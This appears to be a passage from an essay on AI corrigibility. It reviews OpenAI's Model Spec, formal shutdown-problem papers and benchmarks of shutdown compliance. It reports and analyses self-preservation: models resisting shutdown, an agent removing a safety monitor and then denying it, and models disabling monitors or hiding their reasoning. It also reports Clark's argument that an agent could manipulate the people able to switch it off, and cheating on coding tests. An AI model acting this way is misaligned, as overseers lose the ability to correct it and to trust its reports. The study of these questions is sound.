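OpenAI wants to keep as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to give users the most freedom. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Model Spec itself can supply Root rules, which are at the top level. A user who claims to work for OpenAI should therefore be unable to override a Root rule, even if the claim is true. To change the rule, the company has to change the document and then the model's training. The model doesn't have to judge anyone's honesty, but a mistaken Root rule will take a long time to correct.

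Even with rules at the lower levels, a user can want to break a prohibition they set themselves. In one of the document's examples, a user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks for a lava cake. Placing the order would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would apply it too strictly. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait before deciding. This is more flexible than Instructo-Soar's ban, although asking about every dessert would soon become annoying.

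The October version also adds a Root rule about correction. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the model must remain corrigible and accept that its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, modify, replace or shut it down, and it must obey instructions to pause or abandon its work. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly, and this extends to people's control over future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should say so through proper channels where they exist. The August version already instructed the model not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but had no separate rule about cooperating.

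This is essentially the line between refusing a task and refusing a correction. The model has to defer to legitimate decisions by the people responsible for it, which leaves open how legitimacy is determined. If the model judges legitimacy itself, it could reject a correction by deciding it is illegitimate. If it never considers legitimacy, it would cooperate just as readily with a thief who had stolen a copy of it. A password would settle most everyday cases, but not a dispute within the company about who is in charge.

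The rule about limiting and reporting side effects also moved down, from Root level in August to User level now, so a user can explicitly permit side effects that the model would otherwise avoid. Mowshowitz regrets this, although according to a response he got from Anthropic's model Opus, it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also notes that the new version lists manipulation by third parties among its main risks. Text in a web page, email or file can be made to look like an instruction, and an agent should treat it as information rather than an order.

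### Rules, character and compliance

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. However, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

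The choice resembles the one between "Trust me" and "Green blocks are explosive". A model that understands why it should accept correction may apply the lesson to situations nobody listed. But a model that reasons about a rule's purpose can also be talked into an exception, as the Nao was at the edge of the table. For stopping and shutdown, where an exception could do the most harm, a plain rule seems better, and the company can also teach the reasons.

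Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI (2025) admitted in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, and repeated this a year later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that a week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Under the new Root rule, these would be two violations, evading oversight and giving false information about it.

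Neither a single incident nor ordinary refusal rates can show how often this happens. The AGENTABSTAIN benchmark, for example, measured whether agents declined a task, not whether they would have stopped or accepted a change. An agent could get a perfect score by declining every dangerous task and still disable its monitor, so developers need to test refusal and correctability separately.

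## Whether an agent has reason to resist correction

A stop command and an editable script don't help much if the agent works against them, as when one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor. None of the older agents did anything like this. The argument that their designers' solutions will nevertheless work on today's agents has four premises:

1. Agents that learned tasks from a teacher accepted correction.
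2. Particular mechanisms explain why, such as questions at impasses, a halt command, and scripts that a teacher can edit.
3. Designers can give foundation-model agents the same mechanisms.
4. Nothing else in a foundation-model agent defeats these mechanisms.

The first premise is only partly true. Instructo-Soar accepted no interruptions, and IMPROV took "Stop!" as a hint to try another method. But DIARC halted and changed its scripts on request, and no agent tried to prevent a correction. The third premise is mostly true. KnowNo gives a language model a rule for when to ask, and ordinary software can halt a robot. An agent can also keep its learned tasks outside the model, where they are easier to edit than lessons in the weights.

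The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the mechanisms explain how teachers could correct the older agents but not why the agents didn't resist. A simpler explanation is that the agents couldn't represent correction as something to avoid. Rosie, for example, searched for actions that would achieve a goal, such as getting a jar into the pantry. If its designers had added the facts that a teacher who enters the kitchen will stop the task and that a locked door keeps the teacher out, the same search might have led Rosie to lock the door first.

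Nobody gave the older agents a test like that. Their record shows that designers can make correction work, but not that a capable agent with a motive to avoid correction would allow it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise.

### Soares and colleagues' conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues make the same distinction in *Corrigibility* (2015). They consider it straightforward to program a simple agent to shut down when someone presses a button. The problem arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers, or building new agents without buttons. It has a reason to do these things because it can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and its goal doesn't change.

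They want a corrigible agent to tolerate or help with correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. To study part of this problem mathematically, they set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
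3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose a task is worth 10 points to an agent, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. At a cost of 1 point from the task, the agent can block the button, or it can misbehave so that the chance of a press rises to 90%. What it prefers depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

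| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 16 | 9 | **27.9** |

An agent leaves its shutdown button alone only when it values shutting down about as much as carrying on. Designing an agent to value the two equally is called utility indifference. This removes the agent's motive to interfere with the button, but it also gives the agent no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

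Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would work. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all five conditions.

### The off-switch game

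An agent might instead accept correction because it isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. When the robot is considering an action, it can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

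Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its options are worth, on average:

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Let the person decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The last figure assumes that the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to such a person. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly gains, however confident it is.

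Real people make mistakes. Suppose the robot is now 95% sure that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time:

- **Act:** 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5
- **Let the person decide:** 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

The robot now does better by bypassing the switch, even though its only goal is still to benefit the person. It would defer only if the person's error rate were below about 9.5%. As with the value-of-asking rule, consulting someone is worthwhile only if their judgement adds enough to the agent's own.

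Sometimes the robot should bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident would reason the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this concern with a model in which the person first communicates their preferences. In that model, if the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

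Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The basic game also treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself, and then decide whether to act.

### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders from a person. If the robot always obeys, it can do no better than the person's own judgement. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of their preferences can do better by working out what they want and doing it. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

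This works badly if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. The robot that carried a mug too high did so because its model was missing a feature for height. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

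A robot can check whether its model of a person's preferences is missing features by obeying the person's first ten orders. After each order, it works out what it would have done if it had inferred the preferences from that order alone. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

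Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single programming mistake makes a robot ignore an order to shut down. A safe action is always worth 1 to the person, while a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. Because this robot rates both possible outcomes of the risky action above the safe one, it takes the risky action whatever the person says. The resulting disasters occur in 5% of all cases and reduce the average outcome by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the robot can gain at best.

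Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order solves this. The person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, a faulty robot will take that route. One form of utility indifference gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as for continuing. This prevents the detour if taking it would leave the robot worse off, but not if it would bring even a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

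Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified part of the system works. The same argument supports giving a dangerous robot an emergency button that doesn't depend on its language model. But a capable agent might find a way around the button, so researchers still need to look for an agent that has no incentive to avoid shutdown.

### Rewarding an agent as though it had refused

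*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a method meant to remove the motive for such detours. The method gives the agent a free option to refuse shutdown and other changes to its goal. Before each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would get under its original goal if it refused. It then receives that amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

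Suppose an agent can go directly to a target, past a point where people may ask it to shut down, or first make a detour to disable those requests. Let the bonus be 1:

| Plan | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 4 | **11** |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

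Since the agent can refuse a change without penalty, the detour only wastes time, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The agent receives the reward when it chooses an action and doesn't consider rewards from later actions, so it gains nothing from having the same goal later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, provided that the goal doesn't include keeping the goal and that every other way of blocking a change leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

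In one experiment, simulated agents had to cross a square that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. In two test settings, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the requests came. The four alternatives each accepted shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs. One of them, which had no option to refuse, learned to disable the requests in 62% and 80% of runs, the behavior Carey warned about.

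Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the goal was to pass and the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

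The experiment behind the 73% figure is close to the test that nobody gave the older agents, and its result counts against the fourth premise. These models had a motive and an easy way to avoid oversight, and they usually did. But the experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether training would make the better behaviour last.

The transformed goal made the models easier to stop but no more honest in how they did the task, and they cheated in about 92% of cases. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to change.

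### Ranking correction above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a rule above it. If the agent can earn at most 10 points from the task and loses 200 for failing to wait, acting without permission is never worthwhile. Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of the off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait. In longer tasks, the chance of a violation stays limited if the agent has learned each goal accurately enough and plans well enough.

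An agent that always waits makes a lot of work for the person, much like DISCIPLE, which asks for approval of every step. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. The guarantee that an agent that always waits will do more good than harm assumes, among other things, that the person switches it off whenever its proposed action would be worse than shutting down, which is a lot to ask of someone who has to approve every step.

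The proof doesn't cover an agent that somebody has tampered with. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate the rules, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. It is feasible, however, to check whether the agent will violate the rules within a fixed number of steps.

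### Correction as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an agent's only basic goal should be to help a particular person, whom they call the principal, understand, guide and correct it. The agent would do tasks because instructions are one way the principal corrects it. If the principal asked for pictures of cats, the agent would draw them, since ignoring the request would weaken the principal's control.

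One hypothesis is that corrigibility could reinforce itself, because a nearly corrigible agent would want to become better at supporting its principal's control. The paper that suggests this proposes experiments on models of different sizes but reports no results.

The proposal runs into difficulty when the principal wants less control, as when a user tells the agent to stop asking so many questions. Obeying respects the user's authority, but each question the agent skips may lead to a mistake the user doesn't get to correct. It seems best for the agent to comply but still ask about actions that are hard to reverse, and to list its other assumptions where the user can check them. If the user objects even to those questions, the agent has to weigh a direct instruction against the user's ability to give useful ones later, and having a single goal doesn't make that choice easy.

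Potham and Harms also count some refusals as failures. In one of their examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and the agent offers accurate history instead. They classify this as not corrigible because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control. An agent can refuse the pamphlet and still pass the four tests of correctability, like the kitchen robot that won't run a blender with a fork inside. Potham and Harms do propose technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal says, and holding principals legally responsible.

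### Objections to the shutdown problem

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether capable agents are likely to resist shutdown when it matters most. Staying switched on would help with many goals, but an agent can have several goals at once, and some may favour shutting down. To support the claim that AI threatens human survival, one would have to show that agents would resist shutdown even when staying on would cause a catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

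Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request gives the agent new information. A dog may want to eat something it has found on a walk but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that cares about people should treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing could be disastrous.

This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, so it fails in the same circumstances. A robot with Carey's sign error would learn nothing from the request, and a confident enough robot would attribute the request to human error. Thorstad is right that these failures need not lead to catastrophe, but an agent that ignores a request to stop deleting emails has still failed a test of correctability.

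Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a benevolent agent may have reason to weaken people's control over it. The argument applies to an agent that is sure of its goal and its ability to pursue it, and therefore sees no benefit in being overruled. If its goal is human welfare, it won't kill anyone to stay switched on, but it might manipulate the few people who can switch it off.

For example, suppose an agent looks after a million people equally, and ten of them can shut it down. Misleading those ten might halve their welfare, which would reduce total welfare by 0.0005%. If there is a 1% chance that they would otherwise shut the agent down, and a shutdown would halve everyone's welfare, misleading them prevents an expected loss of 0.5%, a thousand times as much. The calculation changes if the agent thinks the ten might catch its mistakes. Clark concedes that it is unclear how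 many AI systems are as sure of their goals as this agent.

Thorstad is also concerned that making agents indifferent to shutdown can make them less useful. Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long one would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. Choosing the short run is a large loss if the agent could safely have been allowed to keep working.

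### What shutdown tests have found

The best-known shutdown experiment gives mixed evidence. As Thorstad describes it, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

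The first result is weak evidence of disobedience, because the models were told to finish the problems but not to accept shutdown. Thorstad adds that the task was harmless and that another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Grok 4's result with the explicit instruction is stronger evidence.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. In 63,000 tests, they inserted six kinds of shutdown request at different points in recordings of agents at work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

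The signature check made a large difference. In separate runs without it, the models failed to comply far more often on most tasks. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files and database results, which an agent should ignore. These are the results for five models on the second set of tasks:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
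|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, Fable 5 rarely obeyed fake requests but often ignored genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. With a signature, Fable 5 always complied on these tasks. This supports giving an agent a key or password to check.

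Some models kept working even after confirming a request. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi K3 postponed one confirmed shutdown, explaining that it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In another test, it treated a budget warning that told it to stop immediately as a reason to work faster. These explanations suggest a preference for finishing the task more than a wish to survive, though what a model writes isn't reliable evidence of why it acted.

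The low failure rates are weak evidence about the most worrying kind of resistance, in which an agent prevents a request from arriving, because the researchers put each request directly in front of the model. A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Biyani and colleagues point out that scenarios from existing tests can enter a model's training data, which may help it recognise them.

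A model that recognises 95% of tests, complies whenever it suspects one, and resists whenever it doesn't would fail only 5% of the tests but might resist nearly every real shutdown. A low failure rate alone couldn't rule out such a model. Developers can also monitor agents in real use, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports signs that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Tests that look more like ordinary work would be better evidence. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise tests as tests when they were based on real developers' sessions. In those tests, four of the seven models always complied, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 6.1% of the time.
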